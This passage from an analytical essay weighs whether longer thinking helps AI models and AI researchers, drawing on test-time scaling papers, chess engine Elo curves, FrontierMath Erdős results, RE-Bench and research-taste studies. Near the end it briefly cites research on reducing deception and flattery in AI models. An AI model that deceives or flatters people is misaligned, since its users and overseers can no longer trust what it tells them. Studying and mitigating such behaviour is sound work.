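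Some of the reported decline may come from selection. Gema and colleagues either asked the model to think longer or had it answer each question five times and ranked the answers by length. With the second method, an answer may be long because the model got confused early on. When questions included five maths distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest, but it showed no such fall when the researchers set the thinking budget. On logic puzzles, o3-mini did worse in its longer answers when it chose the length itself, but better when asked to think longer. These differences resemble Howard's finding in online chess that longer thinking was associated with worse moves, while giving players more time on the clock improved their moves.

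Opus 4's decline is harder to explain this way, because it appeared when the researchers set the budget. In the error model of a fixed mind, extra time never makes decisions worse. To fit Opus 4's results, the built-in part of the error would have to grow as Opus 4 kept reasoning. Opus 4 may have taken the instruction to think hard as a sign that the question was harder than it looked.

Gema and colleagues chose tasks that would reveal failures, and they found that accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on ordinary arithmetic tests. Later work suggests that the effect of longer reasoning depends on training as well as on the task. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about sound, and its accuracy collapsed when it reasoned for longer. After the researchers trained it with rewards for good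 reasoning steps, its accuracy rose with reasoning length to a peak of 76.5%. When they also penalised needless reasoning, accuracy peaked at 77.1% with about 35 to 40 tokens, so the best amount of thinking can be quite small.

### One long chain or many short ones

The value of repeated attempts depends on how often a single attempt succeeds. If each independent attempt has a probability *p* of solving a problem, then

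chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, seven attempts give it a better than even chance of success. At 1% it needs 69 attempts, and at 0.1% it needs 693. A tenfold drop in the chance of success therefore requires about ten times as many attempts. As a result, according to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), once a model has solved the easy problems, each further one often needs exponentially more computation, and progress stalls at any practical budget.

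The formula also assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer, and voting doesn't always select one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, sampling more answers makes the wrong one more likely to win the vote.

In 2025, GPT-5 Pro attempted 48 very hard maths problems from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* twice. It solved 6 in each run, but not the same 6, for a total of 8 different problems. The second attempt thus added about 4 percentage points, provided that a grader picked out the right answers.

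In most comparisons at equal numbers of tokens, one long chain of reasoning beats a vote among several independent chains. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, tested five open models on three sets of reasoning problems and found that chains building on earlier attempts beat voting in 95.6% of the combinations they tried. *L1* (2025), which describes a model trained to control the length of its reasoning, reports that voting was almost always worse than thinking longer, although voting still raised accuracy by more than 10% in some cases.

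Voting among several answers helps least when a task has many steps that depend on each other. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, on tasks that required a long series of correct steps. Voting among answers written without reasoning barely helped, even when those answers together used as many tokens as one answer with reasoning.

Some problems can't be solved with any practical number of short reasoning chains. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) prove that one long chain can be worth exponentially many short ones for deciding which points in a network are connected. As a simplified example, take a maze with 20 forks, where the wrong turn at each leads to a short dead end. A chain just long enough to follow one path has about one chance in a million of containing every correct turn, while a chain a few times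 longer has room for backing out of each dead end and is certain to reach the exit.

Two papers suggest the opposite. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that, with a budget of 16,000 tokens, parallel chains were about 22% more accurate than one chain that the researchers kept extending with prompts to think more. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) found that, for the open models QwQ and R1-Distill-32b, fresh attempts produced at least one correct answer on many more problems than repeated revisions did.

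The conflict probably comes more from how researchers lengthen the chain of thought than from serial thinking itself. A model prompted to continue past the point where it would have stopped may abandon a correct answer, whereas the model in *L1* had learned to use the length it was given. Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds also favours parallel attempts, which tend to be more varied than revisions of one answer. Nearly all of these experiments used open models from 2025 or earlier, so the balance between serial and parallel thinking may differ for the strongest systems of late 2026.

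Two methods that generate the same number of tokens can differ in computation and waiting time. As a chain of reasoning gets longer, the model has more text to refer back to for each new token, so later tokens take more computation. Separate, shorter attempts avoid this and can run in parallel. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports that skipping the reasoning step and choosing among many short answers can beat one fully reasoned answer, with a much shorter wait. Users who want a good answer soon may care more about the wait than the number of tokens.

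### Open mathematical problems at a fixed price

Benchmarks with known answers can't show whether extra thinking leads to new discoveries. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom therefore tested AI agents on 68 conjectures from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. The agents had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time.

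GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other leading models solved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets and different agent setups, Astra solved three more:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution | Working time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
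| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

The main run accidentally gave Astra more than its intended $300 budget, because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices and Adamczewski and Bloom metered it at an older model's rates. Attempts that ran out of money had actually spent $545 to $572. At true prices, Astra had solved no problems by $200, two by $250 and a third by $405, and it solved no more after that. The third, problem 1, doesn't count towards the official score because it went over $300. The agent saw the wrong balance throughout, so it might have paced itself differently with a true $300 limit.

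Finding the five solutions cost more than $220,000 across all attempts. The main run produced three of them and cost around $37,000, assuming its 65 unsuccessful attempts cost about $550 each. Spending about six times as much in total brought two more solutions, or slightly less than one per doubling. This rate is very rough because the later attempts varied in setup as well as budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) leaves a systematic test of larger budgets to future work.

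Repeated attempts helped with very few problems. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time it tried. All 172 attempts it completed at 56 of the unsolved problems failed, with two to five attempts at each. Its average chance of success per attempt on those was probably below 2%. Only problems 1, 548 and 571 had mixed results, so another attempt could make the difference there. However, after a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that repeated attempts had produced three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74, and three among the four proofs of problem 126.

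Some of the extra money pays for writing the proof in Lean rather than for finding the idea. An AI-generated solution to a different Erdős problem, on unit distances, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. On other problems, Astra could have found the right argument but run out of budget while writing it in Lean.

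By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. So at least some of the problems Astra kept failing to solve could be solved by another attempt, though Epoch's list doesn't show whether a better model or a larger budget was responsible.

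### Human experts and agents on the same tasks

Unlike the Erdős tests, RE-Bench included human contestants working under the same time limits as the AI systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published it in November 2024. It consists of seven machine-learning engineering tasks, such as making a program run faster. METR compared 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts with attempts by agents built on the leading models of the time. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 1 means matching a strong reference solution.

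With two hours in total per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents wrote and tested code quickly, while a person probably needs much of the first two hours to understand the task. The experts kept finding improvements after the agents had mostly stopped.

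METR's 32-hour result is the best result from several attempts that added up to 32 hours. The human attempts came from different experts, so the result doesn't show how well one expert would do in 32 hours. Only the change between two and eight hours measures how much the same person gains from working longer.

The 2024 agents did best when METR split their time into many short attempts and kept the best result. Newer agents can benefit from much longer runs. Astra, for example, disproved problem 1 after 84 hours. But the newer agents worked on different tasks, so we can't tell from these results whether human experts still gain more from extra time.

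### Why the scales don't convert

The curves for AI models often look like those for chess engines, with large gains at first and smaller ones later. Komodo's gain per doubling fell from 144 to 51 Elo over eight doublings. In tests where Astra could keep only its notes, its gain per effort level fell from 16 percentage points to about 3 as effort rose. But percentages and Elo points measure different things, and equal gains in percentage points can represent very different improvements.

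Applying the Elo formula to test scores, with each puzzle treated as an opponent, would make the o3 preview's rise from 76% to 88% worth 146 points. A rise from 44% to 56%, also 12 percentage points, would be worth 84 points, and a rise from 88% to 100% would be worth infinitely many.

The choice of problems also affects how a test's score rises with budget. If as many problems cost between $10 and $100 to solve as between $100 and $1,000, each tenfold increase in budget adds the same number of solutions. If most cost about $50, the same model's score jumps at $50 and then levels off. In a chess match, the result depends on the gap between the two players, and the opponent's strength also varies with its own thinking time.

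Elo ratings for AI models don't make their gains directly comparable with those of chess engines. Opus 5 gained 114 points between high and max effort on AA-Briefcase, which means an expected score of 66% against its own high setting. Komodo gained almost the same, 112 points, when its time doubled from 40 to 80 seconds. But the two ratings come from separate pools and different kinds of contest, and the step from high to max may be much more or less than a doubling. RE-Bench uses another scale, on which "twice the score" makes sense only because METR set zero at the starting solution. Elo has no such zero point, so a rating of 3000 isn't twice as good as one of 1500.

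Time odds, or their equivalent in money, avoid the problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 11 points on Agents' Last Exam at about a quarter of the estimated cost. The cost ratio at equal scores must therefore be larger than four, although, as with Stockfish 17 and 14, the comparison holds only for the settings tested.

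## How a faster AI researcher could use the extra thinking time

An AI researcher that starts thinking ten times faster can make ten times as many decisions of the same quality, or make the same number and think ten times as long about each. It can also split the gain, such as by thinking four times as long about each decision and still finishing sooner. The best split depends on how long the experiments take, which a laboratory knows, but also on how much extra thought improves the choice of experiments, and nobody has measured that.

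### A project with fast or slow experiments

Suppose a project has 20 rounds. In each round, the AI thinks for 10 hours about what the last result means and what to try next, then runs one experiment. Its thinking now speeds up tenfold, while the experiments take as long as before. A round then takes

time per round = x/10 + E

where *x* is the amount of thought, counted in hours at the old speed, and *E* is the length of the experiment in hours. If the AI makes the same decisions as before, *x* stays at 10 and each round gets nine hours shorter, which saves 180 hours over the project. If the project takes as long as it used to, the AI can put 100 hours' worth of thought into each experiment instead of 10. Both figures are the same for short and long experiments, but 180 hours can be most of a project or a small part of it.

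| Length of each experiment | Project at the old speed | Ten times faster, same decisions | Break-even for twice the thought, old speed | Break-even for twice the thought, ten times faster |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 minutes | 207 hours | 27 hours | 97% | 75% |
| 10 hours | 400 hours | 220 hours | 50% | 9% |
| 100 hours | 2,200 hours | 2,020 hours | 9% | 1% |

The break-even columns show how much more valuable the average experiment must become before it pays to think twice as long. If *V*(*x*) is the average value of an experiment that follows *x* hours of thought, then

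progress per hour = V(x) / (x/10 + E)

Thinking longer is worthwhile if it raises *V* by a larger percentage than it lengthens the round. With 10-hour experiments, doubling the thinking time at the old speed lengthened a round from 20 hours to 30, or by 50%. At the new speed, it lengthens a round from 11 hours to 12, or by 9%.

Thinking longer slows the project considerably when experiments take 20 minutes, because the AI could nearly finish another round in the same time. If experiments take 100 hours, making the same decisions faster ends the project only 8% sooner, so the AI may as well think harder about each one. In between, it makes sense to use some of the extra speed to finish sooner and some to think longer. With 10-hour experiments, for example, the AI could put 40 hours' worth of thought into each round and still finish in 280 hours instead of 400.

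Real projects cover this whole range. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes an AI agent working on sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding what a neural network represents internally, where each experiment takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. At the other extreme, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) observes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that doubling the speed of all astronomers would just make them more frustrated about telescope time. He also points out that most laboratories close overnight so that their researchers can sleep, which suggests that people limit the pace of most research more than instruments do. Overnight closing is weaker evidence about AI research, because training runs continue while researchers sleep.

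The example leaves out the thinking an AI can do while an experiment runs. At ten times the speed, it could do 1,000 hours' worth of planning during a 100-hour experiment, though before seeing the result. The example also ignores money. If the price per token stays the same, ten times as much thought costs about ten times as much at any speed. A laboratory with spare processors could also run many experiments at once, which would favour making more decisions with less thought on each.

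### Ten times as long is 3.3 doublings

Thinking ten times as long means about 3.3 doublings of thinking time (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32). The chess results show how much the gain from those doublings depends on the initial thinking time. The table adds up the measured gains from each doubling and, where needed, includes a fraction of the gain from the next one. Braun tested tenfold increases directly, so his figures need no conversion.

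| Player | Thinking time before and after | Elo gain | Expected score against the slower self |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Houdini 3 | 2,000 to 20,000 positions a move | 887 | 99% |
| Houdini 3 | 410,000 to 4.1 million positions a move | 330 | 87% |
| Komodo 9.3 | 10 to 100 seconds a game | 421 | 92% |
| Komodo 9.3 | 256 to 2,560 seconds a game | 213 | 77% |
| Braun's network | 100 to 1,000 searches a move | 469 | 94% |
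| Braun's network | 10,000 to 100,000 searches a move | 137 | 69% |
| Humans, from Regan's estimates | 5 to 50 minutes for 60 moves | 428 | 92% |
| Humans, from Regan's estimates | 15 to 150 minutes for 60 moves | 346 | 88% |

For strong engines with long clocks, the gain could be smaller still. When Stockfish 14 played version 17 from balanced openings, the last measured doubling of its thinking time added only 12 Elo. If later doublings add no more than that, ten times the thinking time would add at most 40 Elo, for an expected score of 56%.

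The error model of a fixed mind gives a similar spread. Thinking ten times as long removes 85% of the expected error for a player who starts with one minute, and 18% for one who starts with 64 minutes.

Nobody has measured such a curve for research decisions. A forecaster therefore can't tell whether extra thinking time would help a current AI researcher a lot, as it does Komodo with ten seconds for a game, or only a little, as it does Stockfish with eight minutes. The number of hours the AI already spends doesn't settle this, because more thought may still improve the answer to a hard question after a week but stop improving the answer to an easy one after a minute.

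### Where chess and research differ

Even if we knew the starting point, the engine curves might not apply to research. An engine knows exactly which position follows each move, even twenty plies ahead. A researcher who imagines the result of an experiment may get it wrong, and every later step in the plan depends on that result. If each imagined step has a 90% chance of being right, a ten-step plan has a 35% chance of being entirely right, and a twenty-step plan has a 12% chance. These errors make looking further ahead less useful, so chess overstates the value of extra thought for research. The difference is smaller in mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a test can confirm each step.

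An engine also starts with a complete list of legal moves, while a researcher has to think of the options, and the best experiment may not occur to them on the first day. Extra time may produce a new idea that is worth more than a better ranking of the old ones. The gain from extra time is therefore larger than chess suggests for a researcher who keeps finding new options, and smaller for one who keeps returning to the same few, like the players who couldn't stop thinking about the smothered mate.

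A researcher would gain less from extra thought alone than chess suggests, for two reasons. First, feedback in chess is quick and clear. Developers can test a change to an engine over tens of thousands of games, so its evaluation of positions is well tuned before a game begins. A researcher completes far fewer projects and rarely learns what a rejected experiment would have shown. Second, search helps an engine partly because many lines of play end in positions that are easier to judge than the current one, such as a checkmate or the loss of a queen. An imagined research programme often ends in something as hard to judge as the original question.

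A researcher can spend some of the extra time on small trials and learn from them, whereas an engine gets no new information from a longer search. If thinking time includes such trials, it may be more valuable than the chess results suggest. AI agents already do well where trials give quick, measurable feedback. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception and flattery. Public tests exist for these behaviours, and the agents' best methods reduced them significantly.

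Chess understates how much a researcher could gain from extra thinking time, especially at long thinking times, because draws limit how much a stronger player can gain. Without draws, Komodo's gain from each doubling of thinking time fell much less as thinking time grew. Most research has no equivalent of a position that a good enough opponent can always hold to a draw, and choosing a better question can lead to a result many times as important. Narrow tasks do have limits, though, such as how fast a program can run on a given chip.

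The opponent affects the comparison between chess and research in two opposite ways. In self-play, the opponent also gets more time from one match to the next, so it makes fewer mistakes. A research problem doesn't get harder when the researcher thinks for longer, so in this respect the falling curve understates the benefit of later doublings. But an opponent punishes small errors. By Regan's estimates, losing a few more hundredths of a pawn on each move is enough to lose most games, whereas a slightly worse choice of experiment usually just delays the work a little. Elo therefore overstates how much a small improvement in each decision matters in research.

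These differences aren't known to cancel out. They suggest that chess is a better guide to research with exact checks, such as looking for a proof, than to choosing which problem to spend a year on.

### Faster minds and better minds

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished speed from quality. According to the chapter summary *Superintelligence 5*, a speed superintelligence could do what a human does, but faster, and the outside world would seem very slow to it. A quality superintelligence could do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice. In *Quality superintelligence*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Pablo and Leo add that such a mind would be at least as fast as a typical human mind. Bostrom also describes a collective superintelligence, made up of many smaller minds, which does best on work that they can divide among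 themselves.

In principle, enough time could replace any amount of quality. Yudkowsky imagines a person who can't grasp linear algebra but has endless time, patience and paper. By following rules, this person could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand and write correct answers, but would still not understand linear algebra. The simulation would also take far too long to be useful. Chess has a milder version of this problem, since the time Stockfish 14 needs to match version 17 grows as the games get slower.

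Yudkowsky therefore expects better methods of thinking to matter more than speed, and writes that "sped-up humans would not constitute superintelligences". But he also gives great weight to time, meaning steps that have to happen one after another. The 21st century differs from the 11th mainly because of a long series of discoveries, many of which depended on earlier ones. He thinks an extra decade helps science more than extra scientists do.

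Yudkowsky uses a chess game to support the claim that groups of people scale badly. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a team called The World. More than 50,000 people took part, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move, and four young chess stars and another master advised them. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had read the team's discussions during the game, which he says substantially weakens the evidence. The game also matched one exceptional player against many weaker ones, so it can't show how well a thousand copies of Kasparov would have worked together.

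Yudkowsky's argument about serial steps is a reason to value faster thinking over more minds, but it doesn't show that a faster mind should think longer about each decision. The mind could instead use its speed to make many quick decisions in sequence, each using the result of the one before.

Yudkowsky describes a general argument against expecting much from longer thought as one of three positions in the debate, though he rejects it. According to this argument, a steady gain in performance on most computer science tasks takes exponentially more computing power, so the return on an amount of work *w* grows only like log *w*. Going from one hour of thought to ten would then add as much as going from ten to a hundred. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) makes a similar argument about sharply diminishing returns to computing power, using the progress of chess programs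 since the 1980s as an example, although better software accounts for part of that progress.

Yudkowsky replies that human evolution shows no sign of such diminishing returns, because successive improvements in our ancestors' brains did not each take ten times as long as the one before. But evolution changed the design of those brains, so his reply is evidence about building better minds and provides little evidence about giving a fixed mind more time.

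Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* also examines what limits expertise, drawing on research into human experts. He looks at two parts of expert thinking, recognising patterns and simulating how events might unfold, and concludes that AI could improve substantially on people despite limits to prediction. A faster mind can run more simulations before it decides, but it recognises only the patterns it has already learned. More simulations also don't help much if they all rest on the same wrong assumption.

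Some recent forecasts treat the choice of experiments as the main constraint on AI research. *AI 2027*, a forecast from April 2025, argued that without better selection of experiments, returns would soon diminish sharply because of limited hardware and waiting times. On this view, judgment is valuable because it gets more out of each experiment. The worked example favours deeper thought when experiments are slow for the same reason.

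Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives the strongest recent argument that fast execution can achieve a lot without better judgment. It argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, so the pace depends mainly on how many experiments a laboratory can run and how quickly. In one project it describes, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between a weak and an ideal way of training a model in about a week. AI agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

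Anthropic acknowledges that Claude still falls well short of people in choosing goals, but suggests that research taste may be "just another AI capability" that models first lack and later acquire. Anthropic develops these models, so it has an interest in this view. Even if the view is right, the improvement would come from better models, not from giving the same model more time.

The opposing view is that research judgment comes from experience with feedback, which thinking can't replace. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition support this view, since a researcher who has never seen how similar experiments turned out has had little chance to learn which signs matter. More thinking time lets a researcher draw more conclusions from past experience, but it can't supply missing experience.

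### Agents that left time unused

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions from two unpublished papers. One question was whether researchers can separate a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to detect, without knowing the right answers, that a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate after deployment. The original authors, who had spent months on these questions, graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

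Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for the model's thinking and writing, and GPUs for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computer setups and ran hundreds of experiments. They did all the engineering themselves, except that the researchers had to fix one bug in the agent software. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1. They found the experiments poorly motivated and the conclusions badly supported.

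The agents had plenty of time left to do better. The one working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours on weak evidence, then spent most of its remaining time defending the claim that no such detector could work. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

The agents also had good advice. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents' own review tool never recommended accepting either paper. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again.

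Kirgis and colleagues tentatively conclude that more reasoning at each step might help, but that more days or more resources would not change the results much. The evidence that reasoning might help comes from trial runs on the same two questions with reasoning switched off. The papers from those runs had much weaker literature reviews and worse writing, and the researchers thought them too poor to send to the original authors. No outside expert compared the papers from the two settings, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

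If these agents had run faster, they would probably have produced the same poor papers sooner. Extra thinking time would have helped only if the system had made them spend it on the important choices, such as whether to abandon an approach.

A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol was limited by a different constraint, its budget. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and had only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. It found a more realistic dataset but otherwise failed in similar ways. At ten times the speed, it would have spent the budget in about five hours.

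The study covers only two questions, and Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model. They disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the AI reviewers found the same faults, so bias is unlikely to explain both rejections.

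Anthropic got more favourable results when it tested models' research judgment. It chose 129 moments when one of its researchers had pursued a direction that turned out to be a detour, and asked various models what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work had ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, these figures don't show that the models have better judgment than its researchers. The increase also came from newer models rather than more thinking time.

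### Thinking longer about research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) varied thinking time on choices between research ideas. They showed AI models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. The test has 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They estimate that an expert would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time.

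Claude Fable 5 scored 48% at low effort, about the same as guessing, and 60% at maximum effort. When it had to rate each proposal separately, its score rose from 46% to 58%. None of the other four models, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, improved in both formats. This may mean that a model needs some research judgment before extra thinking helps.

But the gain could also be chance. If we treat the low-effort and maximum-effort scores as independent, a difference of 12 percentage points on 92 pairs has a margin of error of about 14 points. The second format used the same pairs, so it only partly confirms the first, and testing five models makes it more likely that one of them will improve by luck. The models' answers averaged only a few hundred to several thousand tokens, so the test shows very little about what a model would gain from thinking about a proposal for ten days instead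 of one.

Even at maximum effort, the models made some errors because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the short question it was written for, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. The sample is small, but the result suggests that changing a model's input can help at least as much as letting it think longer.

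The human judgments behind the test also show how hard these choices are. Researchers had 90 minutes to assess five groups of three proposals, or about six minutes per proposal. They then spent about twelve minutes per group discussing their disagreements with a colleague and could revise their scores. For judgments that researchers marked as strongly confident, agreement with colleagues outside the discussion rose from 59% before the discussion to 68% after it. Across all judgments, agreement went from 53% to 49%, so the extra time and discussion did not improve agreement overall.

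These scores all measure agreement between people, and nobody ran the proposed experiments to see which were worth doing. A model that thought longer and reached a better conclusion than the researchers would lose points for disagreeing with them.

Recordings of the discussions suggest that more time could resolve some disagreements. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a second reading could fix. In another 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work and would have needed to look it up. The largest group, 23%, came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. Thinking longer might make each researcher's reasons clearer, but someone would have to run the experiment to find out who was right.
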